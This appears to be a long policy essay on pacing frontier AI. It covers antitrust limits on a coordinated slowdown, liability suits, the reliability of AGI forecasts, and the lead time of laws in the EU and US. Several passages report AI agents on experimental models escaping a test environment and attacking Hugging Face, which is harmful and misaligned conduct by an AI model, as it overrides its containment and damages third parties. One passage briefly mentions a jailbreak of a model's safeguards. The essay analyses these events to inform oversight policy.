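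Not everyone accepts that antitrust law is a real obstacle to a coordinated slowdown. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman told staff in September OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) urged the companies to act at once and negotiate a framework for slowing down that outsiders could verify. The legislators' encouragement would not protect a company in court, so antitrust law may still deter a binding pact, but it does not prevent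 a company from slowing down by itself.

### Making a company bear more of the loss

California is trying to make OpenAI pay for harm caused by its models. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 16 November, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

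Bonta blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety (Bot Mutiny, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem every major AI company had identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

California wants $2,500 from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, for every proven violation of its Unfair Competition Law. It also wants restitution, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and court orders to change OpenAI's practices (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). If a court counted each of the 700 agents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total only $3.5 million. Losing profits or having to change how it tests models could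 cost OpenAI much more.

A victory for the state would also show other companies that they may have to pay for similar harm, which would raise s in the formula for when a precaution is worthwhile. Because this would apply to every company at once, a careful one would lose less ground to its rivals. But the attack on Hugging Face did little economic damage, and a suit after a far larger disaster couldn't recover more than the company was able to pay.

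### Could companies have acted alone?

Anthropic's roughly $900 billion of spending commitments show that a company can plan well ahead for its own business. They also make slowing down expensive, because the payments due within a year come to almost $6 billion a month. But Anthropic chose to make these commitments, so its competitors are not wholly to blame for that expense.

Critics find the appeal to competition too convenient. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine but thinks it comes second to commercial ambition, since "he is not worried enough to delay going public". A company can delay a share sale without a rival's agreement, and OpenAI said in September that it would put off its own beyond 2026 while it continued its safety work, according to ABC News.

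Companies also had earlier opportunities to pause. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no company paused. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. If he is right, the companies lost little by continuing, but this is a different defence from saying that their rivals left them no choice. It also doesn't justify delaying a pause once models had become capable enough to study.

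The racing model also partly supports the critics. A leader can choose a level of safety up to Δ / e, so a company with a clear lead can give up part of it without being overtaken. Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead. Competition therefore makes restraint harder but not impossible, and companies may overstate the difficulty. Each may also believe that it is more careful than the others, and conclude that everyone is safer if it stays in front.

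If competition is the obstacle, companies should welcome rules that bind everyone. Amodei has proposed legislation that includes testing, outside evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Karpf replies that Anthropic consistently asks for regulation that gives it an advantage, such as making its testing practices compulsory for others. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) likewise thinks that slowing the frontier would protect the leading companies from competition. That is plausible for testing requirements that smaller companies would struggle to afford. A speed limit should have the opposite effect, because it would bind the leaders first and give the others time to catch up.

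## The view that long-range forecasts are too uncertain to act on

Even a patient company with no rivals would need to estimate how much good a precaution is likely to do. Some critics think that AI risk forecasts cannot provide that estimate, and that decision-makers are right to give them little weight. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral student there, make the best-known case for this view. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they examine estimates of the chance that AI wipes out humanity. They object to governments using these estimates to justify restrictions on AI, but they don't object to them as an academic exercise and accept that companies may find them helpful.

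### Probabilities without a method

Forecasters usually get a probability from past cases or from a reliable model. Car insurers count accidents among similar drivers. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but they can extrapolate from thousands of recorded small ones. They also use data from nuclear tests to work out how big an impact would darken the skies and ruin harvests. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasts of extinction by AI have neither kind of support, because nothing like it has happened and no comparable model describes technological progress or government.

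That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a months-long tournament on threats to humanity that compared specialists with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the specialists said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. Participants could earn money by persuading one another, but few changed their minds.

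A good record on other questions does not show which forecasters to believe about rare disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine an ideal forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and a cautious one who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%. The cautious forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of ten thousand, but such events are so rare that the error would barely affect the score. With the logarithmic score, a standard way of marking forecasts, it would take about a hundred million predictions to tell the two apart if they answered different questions. If they answered the same questions, luck would affect both scores in much the same way, but it would still take roughly 100,000 predictions.

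The same scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who called an event impossible if it happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose a higher probability. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who worry about AI are more likely to take up AI forecasting.

Their case depends on a political principle as well as statistics. They hold that a government should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. If it wants to ban the release of open models, which anyone can download, it owes an explanation to the people who would lose out.

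AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns for accountability in the use of AI, calls the problem false precision. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, point out that the probability of heads comes from repeated coin tosses, whereas the probability of human-level AI by 2030 comes from expert opinion. They also object to multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by the value of all future generations, because the result outweighs any concern for people alive today.

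This objection is strong against calculations that depend on vast future populations, but most precautions can be justified without such calculations. Cutting the chance of a $100 billion loss by one percentage point is worth $1 billion to society before discounting, even counting only people alive today.

In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus defends using numbers in forecasts because they let others track who has been right. Nobody can score a forecaster who only calls AI "a serious danger".

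If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can say that it is small either. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. That is a reasonable rule for governments, but it does not help an AI company decide whether to delay its own model, because the company can do that without anyone's consent.

### If AI spreads slowly

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments will probably have time to watch and respond, because they expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working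 hours.

They want governments to choose policies that help whatever happens, such as early-warning systems, whistleblower protection and mandatory accident reporting. They admit that some of their other proposals, including support for open models, might make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

Slow adoption gives workers and regulators time, but it does much less to hold back attackers, who don't have to wait for organisations to change their habits. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They rely on stronger defences against misuse, such as screening orders for synthetic biology and testing the security of hospitals and power grids. They think that restricting access to dangerous models would gain a few months at most, because open models follow closely behind.

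They also argue in their 2025 essay that most of the risk comes from using AI rather than developing it. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 counts somewhat against that view, because OpenAI was still testing the models responsible.

### Dates that change with the question

In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the automation of all labour. These dates are hard to reconcile because jobs consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the 69-year gap to the time businesses need to adopt AI. But the survey's instructions were to consider feasibility, not adoption, so much of the gap probably comes from the wording of the questions. People may find it harder to imagine a machine replacing a surgeon than doing each of a surgeon's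 tasks.

Even when the definition stays the same, researchers' answers imply different dates depending on whether they are asked for the year in which the chance reaches 50% or for the chance by a given year. Wording effects like this can move an estimate by ten to fifteen years.

Forecasting sites need questions they can eventually settle, so they tend to choose narrower targets, which AI can reach sooner. Metaculus users gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy, because exam results do not show whether AI can replace workers.

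A ministry planning a 30-year programme would reach opposite conclusions from a forecast of 2047 and a forecast of 2116. It would do better to ask whether AI has the particular ability that worries it, such as breaking into a power grid without help.

### Forecasts that have come due

Many forecasts have expected AI progress to come later than it did. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt asked professional forecasters how well the best model would do on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022. They predicted 12.7%, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. Google's Minerva model scored about 50% that month. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasters underestimated progress again in Steinhardt's next contest, and that AI experts underestimated it by even more. Researchers surveyed in mid-2022 thought it would be years before AI could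 write a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT, released a few months later, could write one.

Mathematics has produced several such surprises. In 2020 the computer scientist Christian Szegedy predicted that computers would surpass people at proving theorems by 2030. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) recalls that mathematicians took this for a joke, and that it now looks conservative. Forecasts also vary widely for the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving one by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30%. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the problems, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026 (Live Science, "Why would you ruin your career?", September 2026).

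AI can also progress so quickly that little time passes between a warning and the event. In late 2023 the best model scored 39% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, while specialists with doctorates scored 65%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that models passed the specialists within about a year. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's systems earned 28 of 42 points. Experts had to translate the problems into formal language first, and the computers worked for days. A year later the company's model earned 35 points, enough for a gold medal, working in ordinary language and within the time limit for human contestants.

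The Forecasting Research Institute has since checked the short-range predictions from its 2022 tournament. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. They covered subjects including bioweapons, renewable energy and AI benchmarks (*What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*). *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall.

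The specialists did better than the superforecasters on AI, though both groups were too cautious. Specialists had given an average probability of 24.6% to the AI outcomes that occurred, and superforecasters 9.7%, according to a summary by the Longterm Wiki. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that anyone who must use extinction estimates should prefer those of the superforecasters. It does not show that the specialists' 3% estimate is right, because anyone who expects fast progress will look accurate during a period of fast progress, whatever they know about extinction.

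Earlier forecasters often predicted advances in AI too soon. An analysis of 95 predictions about AI found that experts did no better than amateurs, and that people tended to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they were asked. In late 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, moved his own estimate from about 2027 to about 2030. AI's economic effects have also been slower than test results might suggest. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan noted that economic growth was still ordinary and American unemployment was still below 5%.

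The tendency of forecasts to predict progress later than it happens is therefore clearest for test scores, which are only loosely connected to harm. Even so, this tendency is a poor reason to ignore warnings. A planner who trusted the 2021 forecasts would have prepared too late, and waiting for the experts to agree would have delayed preparation further.

### What the 2026 review finds wrong with the methods

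Sarma and colleagues describe these weaknesses more fully in their April 2026 review, which was drafted mostly by AI models under the direction of human researchers. Nobody has a record of predicting AGI correctly, because it has not arrived. It is also unclear whether AI specialists or skilled forecasters deserve more weight, since each group lacks the other's expertise.

The tests that forecasters use to track AI progress quickly become less useful. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86% in 2023, close to the level of human experts. Most leading models then scored within a few points of one another, so the test could no longer distinguish between them. Some models may also have scored high because they had seen the questions during training. When researchers removed one of the possible answers from MMLU questions, GPT-4 correctly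 guessed the missing answer 57% of the time.

AI companies can also influence the tests. OpenAI paid to develop FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed to it did not know this until the day OpenAI announced a new model's results.

Some of the most influential forecasts estimate when computers will match the processing power of the human brain. But estimates of that power differ by factors of ten or more, and a modest change in the estimate can move the predicted date by decades. Single teams built most of these models, and other researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce them.

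Forecasts can also change what they predict. Gordon Moore's observation about the growing number of transistors on a chip became a timetable for the semiconductor industry, because each company feared falling behind it. A forecast that AGI will arrive soon may likewise attract investment that speeds up its development.

Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power, the scale of investment and the general shift of forecasts towards earlier dates as robust signals, but particular dates as weak ones. A government that accepts this can reasonably conclude that the danger is approaching without knowing when it will arrive.

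### Deciding without a reliable date

People buy fire insurance without predicting when their house will burn down. Sarma and colleagues compare AI planning to defence planning, in which officials prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. LawAI, a legal research institute, similarly argues for keeping governments' options open. It assumes, among other things, that transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years, that its benefits and risks are deeply uncertain, and that some government oversight will inevitably be needed. *Radical Optionality* adds that uncertainty makes delay tempting, although delay has its own risks.

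A common argument for early preparation is that preparing too late would do more harm than preparing too early. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are not ready, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, governments that prepared in the 2020s will have paid early for testing centres and trained staff, which are useful anyway.

Sarma and colleagues also set out the case against this argument. Money spent on a speculative danger cannot be spent on present ones. Badly designed rules can favour large companies over small ones and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never attempted. These harms are easy to overlook because they are spread widely and arrive slowly. The argument can also justify almost any expense, since any precaution seems worthwhile if the possible catastrophe is large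 enough.

Suppose a government must decide in 2027 how to prepare for AI-assisted attacks on its power grid, and knows only that the danger will arrive in either 2030 or 2045. It can set up a testing team for $1 billion and close it whenever it likes. It can also replace the grid's control systems for $60 billion, which it can't recover. The two measures prevent different kinds of damage. Neither helps if the danger comes in 2045, because by then the team will have closed and the equipment will be obsolete. The example leaves out discounting to keep the sums simple.

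| | Cost | Damage prevented if danger comes in 2030 | Damage prevented if danger comes in 2045 | Worth buying if the chance of 2030 is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing team | $1 billion | $10 billion | None | 10% |
| New control systems | $60 billion | $100 billion | None | 60% |

One adviser thinks there is a 15% chance that the danger comes in 2030, and another thinks there is a 55% chance. Both should still support the testing team and oppose buying the control systems now, so the government can act without settling their disagreement.

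The government may also do better to wait before making the irreversible purchase. Suppose it will learn the true date in 2028, and control systems ordered then would still prevent $80 billion of damage. If p is the chance that the danger comes in 2030, waiting is worth p × (80 − 60), or 20p billion dollars, because the government will buy only if it needs to. Buying now is worth 100p − 60 billion dollars, so it is better than waiting only if p is above 75%, instead of 60%. But if systems ordered in 2028 would not be ready in time, waiting has no value and the threshold returns to 60%. The government may learn the true date from the testing team, which would make the team worth more than the value given in the table.

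The objections matter because the threshold depends heavily on the estimates of cost and damage. If the tests also cost companies $3 billion in paperwork and delays, the threshold for the team rises from 10% to 40%, and the adviser whose forecast is 15% should oppose it. If someone claims that the new control systems would prevent $10 trillion of damage, the threshold for buying them falls to 0.6%, and almost any forecast would justify the purchase. The argument from unequal costs is therefore convincing only for precautions whose full cost is low, and only if the estimate of the damage has some basis.

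Sarma and colleagues accept both sides of the argument and recommend measures that would be useful across many possible dates. For security, however, they think governments should plan for the earlier plausible dates, because building a testing centre too soon would do much less harm than meeting a dangerous ability unprepared. Help for workers can wait until job losses appear, although governments need years to build the programmes that would deliver it. They are wary of automatic triggers because policy did not change dramatically when AI passed many earlier milestones that had once seemed remarkable. This is a difficulty for conditional commitments.

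### Wrong, disputed or no guide to action

A wrong forecast, such as the 2021 prediction for MATH, can mislead decision-makers, and a longer planning horizon would not correct it. An organisation that plans further ahead has to rely more on distant forecasts, which nobody has been able to check. Scoring short-range predictions frequently would help more, because it shows which methods tend to err and in which direction.

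A forecast may also be right but disputed. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used AI models to analyse arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagreed about what would happen next and what causes what, but rarely about present facts. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but differ over how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Evidence about how well people recover from smaller failures might help them agree, though thinking further ahead would not. A precaution like the testing team can be worth funding before they do.

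Other forecasts do not consider any particular action, so a company cannot tell from them how much a precaution would help. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) asked a small panel of experts what the field should study, and making forecasts useful for action was among the panel's highest priorities. A patient organisation might be more willing to pay for such research, but without the results it still would not know how much a precaution would help.

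A longer horizon helps when the forecast is good enough to act on and the organisation ignores it because the harm is too far away. If both dates in the power-grid example are equally likely, the testing team prevents an expected $5 billion of damage at a cost of $1 billion. A government that plans only as far as a 2028 election would still refuse to pay for the team.

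## The view that danger now comes faster than institutions can respond

In 2020, Metaculus users expected AGI in about 50 years, well beyond the end of any budget or business plan of the time. By mid-2026, they expected it in a little over four years. Most companies plan three to five years ahead, so harms that come with AGI, or before it, now fall within an ordinary plan. Some observers conclude that harms that once seemed too distant for institutions to address may now arrive before they can finish a safeguard.

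If this view is right, the danger may come before the next election, so a minister has reason to act even without special concern for the distant future. But an effective response requires a law, trained inspectors and reliable tests, all of which take time to put in place.

### How the expected dates moved

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who worked together on the scenario *AI 2027*, have published unusually full records of how their forecasts have changed. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists their estimates up to January 2026. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Metaculus uses a different definition, which includes some robotics. Its earlier dates come from *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, and the latest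 comes from Metaculus itself. The table shows the date by which each forecast gave AGI a 50% chance of having arrived.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Metaculus users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2050, then 2030 | No figure | About 2070 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 | No figure |
| Early 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | 2031 |
| Early 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 | 2033 |
| Spring to summer 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 | November 2030 |

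The 20-year shift in Kokotajlo's forecast during 2020, from 2050 to 2030, overstates how much his view changed. The 2050 date is a rough guess based on the 40% chance he gave to human-level AI by 2040. The 2030 date was for a "point of no return", which could come before AGI.

The dates in all three columns moved later between early 2025 and early 2026. Kokotajlo said in November 2025 that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in *AI 2027*, and Lifland moved his date partly because he and his colleagues had corrected their model. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) found the same pattern among 15 forecasters and forecasting groups. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025, but only one did during 2025. From January to April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier again.

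The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the latest change. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of the software tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Kokotajlo now thought this length was doubling every four months rather than every 5.5. He also moved his forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software.

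In the second half of 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that its forecast dates had become slightly earlier still. It said the dates assume that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible, so a date that passes because governments slowed the work would not make the forecast wrong.

In August, the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) scored ten predictions from January and found that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than the author had expected. AI was furthest ahead in mathematics, where several systems earned perfect scores at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. But it was still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests by itself.

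Some of the shortest forecasts have already proved too early. In 2023, as The Decoder reported, Metaculus users expected a "weakly general" AI system in January 2026. By mid-2026 they expected it in September 2027. Anthropic had predicted powerful AI by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at around 6%. This record is much better evidence that AGI now falls within ordinary planning periods than that it will arrive in any particular year. These forecasts also concern AGI, and some dangers, such as AI-assisted hacking, can arise before it.

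### Why early warnings did not persuade governments

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares governments to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree while an army cuts down his forest. Congress can take several years to pass a law. Amodei writes that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thinks AI will probably reach that level if current trends continue for another year or two.

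Amodei says he and others in the industry could see where AI was heading but struggled to convince most policymakers and companies. People who judged AI by what it could already do saw something like a new consumer app or cryptocurrency, and thought it needed no special rules. Even officials who believed the warnings would have found it hard to write good policy, because nobody knew what form the harms would take.

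Anthropic and many other safety advocates therefore asked for measures that would keep options open, such as controls on chip exports and better data on AI's effect on jobs. Anthropic also supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. These laws were meant to make companies disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, so that lawmakers could later use this evidence to write more precise rules.

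Amodei thinks Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, settled the argument in spring 2026 by showing that AI hacking could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security. He welcomes policymakers' new interest but worries that their first measures are at least a year behind the technology. He wants qualified outsiders to test every model above a certain level of computing power for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft.

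His explanation is plausible, but it treats policymakers' doubts mostly as a failure to look ahead. Policymakers also had reason to distrust forecasts with no track record, and the people giving the warnings did not always support the proposed remedies. Amodei had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic AI risks that the governor vetoed. A legislator who saw the head of a safety-minded AI company hesitate over the most prominent bill could reasonably have decided to wait.

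### The Collingridge dilemma

Amodei connects this history to a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can change its course cheaply, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies have invested in the technology, people depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge cited an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the worst problem was dust from untarred roads.

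With cars, decades passed between the first clear evidence of harm and the point at which control became very difficult. The worry about AI is that this interval may be shorter than the time it takes to put a law in place. If a law takes three years and the interval is two, a government that waits for clear evidence will be a year late.

Governments could look for evidence earlier, through testing and transparency laws. They could also shorten the lead time or slow the technology down. In the example, if the difficult point came a year later, the law would be in place just in time. This is one reason to take seriously Amodei's later argument for gaining an extra year or two.

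Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can easily correct if they prove wrong. A government can close a testing centre or change its tests, but it cannot recall a model after thousands of people have downloaded it. The advice is less helpful when both action and inaction are hard to reverse. For example, strict rules might drive developers abroad permanently.

### Six generations of models for one law

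If a law takes three years to go from first draft to first inspection, and companies produce a new generation of models every six months, six generations will appear before the law has any effect. Anthropic's flagship releases in mid-2026 came about two months apart. At that rate, there would be 18 releases in three years, although each would be a smaller advance.

The models' abilities may change even more than these numbers indicate. If the length of the tasks they can complete doubles every four months, it doubles nine times in three years, growing by a factor of 512. If lawmakers started drafting a law when models could complete tasks that take a person one hour, models could complete tasks of 512 hours, or about three months of full-time work, by the time the law applied three years later. With a doubling time of 5.5 months, the figure would be about 93 hours, or a little over two working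 weeks. Either trend could end before then.

Whether three years is too long also depends on how fast AI is already speeding up its own development. The AI Futures Project has a simple way to estimate when the automated coder will arrive. Let u be the speed-up that AI gives to programmers at AI companies, so that u = 2 means they work twice as fast. The forecasters assume that u − 1 grows exponentially. If it doubles every d months, the time until the speed-up reaches a target U is

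d × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]

Kokotajlo's middle estimates are a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target speed-up of 20. On these estimates, the automated coder would arrive in about 21 months, well before the three-year law. But the present speed-up is hard to measure. A METR study found values from 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought were too low, and a survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. A present speed-up of 1.04 would lengthen the wait to about 44 months, and one of 4 would shorten it to about 13. The law would come before the automated coder only if the present speed-up were near the bottom of this range.

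Counting generations exaggerates the problem for laws written in general terms. A law that requires outside testing of every model above a certain size covers all six generations in the example and any that follow. Only the tests need to change, and an agency can usually update them without a new law. This is a good reason to prefer Amodei's aviation model to a fixed list of forbidden features.

Governments can also shorten the lead time by doing several things at once. Suppose the three years include 18 months to pass the law, 12 months to develop tests and six months to hire and train inspectors. If the government develops the tests and trains the inspectors while legislators are still debating, the whole process takes 18 months, and only three generations appear before it ends.

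The gain from a faster process can be large even if nobody knows when the danger will arrive. In mid-2026, Metaculus users gave AGI roughly a 25% chance of arriving by March 2028 and a 50% chance by November 2030. A three-year process that began in July 2026 would end in July 2029. If the probability rises steadily between the two forecast dates, the chance that AGI had already arrived by then would be about 37%. An 18-month process starting at the same time would end in January 2028, when the chance would be slightly under 25%.

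### Years in Brussels, hours in Washington

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. Legislators reached a political agreement in December 2023, and the act entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems were to apply from August 2026 for AI used in areas such as hiring, policing and critical infrastructure, and from August 2027 for AI inside products such as medical devices.

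In July 2026 an amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". The first high-risk duties will therefore apply more than six and a half years after the proposal, enough time for 13 generations of models at six months each. The Commission had asked for the delay mainly because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were not ready, so passing the law was only part of the lead time. The amendment itself took just eight months.

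The act's duties for developers of general-purpose models are a better measure of how quickly Europe can respond to catastrophic dangers than its high-risk duties, which deal mostly with harms such as unfair hiring. The general-purpose duties require companies with the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. They began to apply in August 2025, a little over four years after the act was first proposed and two years and eight months after the release of ChatGPT. The three-year law in the example is therefore fairly realistic.

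The United States acted much faster in 2026. President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June, about two months after Anthropic announced what Mythos could do. The order gave agencies 30 days to strengthen government computer systems, and 60 days to create a secret test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing.

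Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers the same day, in the week of Fable 5's public release. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the company planned to start restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

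OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) adds that officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August, close to the 60-day deadline, but refused to publish it.

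The Commerce Department could act within hours because Congress had given the government power over exports long before. The government also had to deal with only one company, whereas the AI Act had to set rules for thousands of companies in 27 countries. The American case suggests that a government can respond quickly to AI if it already has the legal power, but it is weak evidence of how quickly a government could create a new power.

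### Forecasts, demonstrations and incidents

Long-range forecasts do not seem to have directly prompted any of these steps. The Commission's 2021 proposal dealt largely with already visible harms, such as biased software and facial recognition. ChatGPT, which people were already using, made rules for general-purpose models urgent. The Center for American Progress attributes the American executive order to Mythos, whose hacking abilities Anthropic had demonstrated.

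The reason for the export controls is less clear. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the technique revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official instead blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about vulnerabilities. Neither side pointed to an actual attack. The administration had also been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, so the order may not have been purely a response to danger.

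Even Amodei, who had warned of these dangers for years, did not call for a slowdown on the basis of forecasts alone. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that AI's growing role in improving itself and the attack on Hugging Face convinced Amodei in September. Forecasts may have helped indirectly, because testers tend to look for the abilities they expect, but governments and companies acted after a demonstration or an incident.

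That pattern is tolerable if small harms come before large ones. Testers found the hacking ability before anyone had used it to cause a disaster, so defenders could begin fixing their software. Biological weapons could be different. Amodei notes that attackers may have a strong advantage over defenders, and that the worst outcome could be far more severe. The first incident that prompts a government to act might therefore already be a disaster.

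### In defence of slow lawmaking

Governments can close businesses and imprison people, and slow procedures make these powers harder to abuse. Amodei accepts that this is often a good reason for legislation to take time. The events of June 2026 show what can go wrong without such procedures. Anthropic said that the order gave no details of the security concern, and the withdrawal affected a product available to hundreds of millions of people. Fortune (2026) points out that it also took Mythos away from security staff who wanted to find and fix flaws before attackers did.

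Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a series of interventions in individual companies, made without clear rules, that left the industry uncertain. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, reports that in October it was still unclear which models the unpublished framework covered. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could secretly favour a political ally or a company in which the president's family had invested. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a dangerous model, but with mandatory disclosure and court review.

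Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, blames poor preparation. He told Politico that officials had dismissed the risks, so they had done "no preparatory work" and hired none of the experts they needed. He called the resulting approvals "almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. Having served the previous administration, Khan is not a neutral witness, but his criticism fits the lead-time argument. Officials who had prepared in 2024 could have acted as quickly in 2026, but with published tests and a right of appeal. Short planning horizons may explain why officials did not prepare, since voters rarely reward preparation for a disaster that has not happened.

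Early rules might also have aimed at the wrong danger. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could foresee that AI might help to make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but not exactly how these risks would appear or how best to test for them. Hacking was the danger that finally moved the American government. He says that when Anthropic wrote fixed lists of safety requirements for its own future models, minor items could take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the largest risks were missing. Such mistakes are much harder to fix in a federal law than in a company's own list.

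The AI Act's history supports this objection. The Commission's 2021 draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models, and ChatGPT was released 19 months later. If legislators had passed the draft within a year, they would have needed to amend it almost at once. The long negotiations gave them time to add the missing rules.

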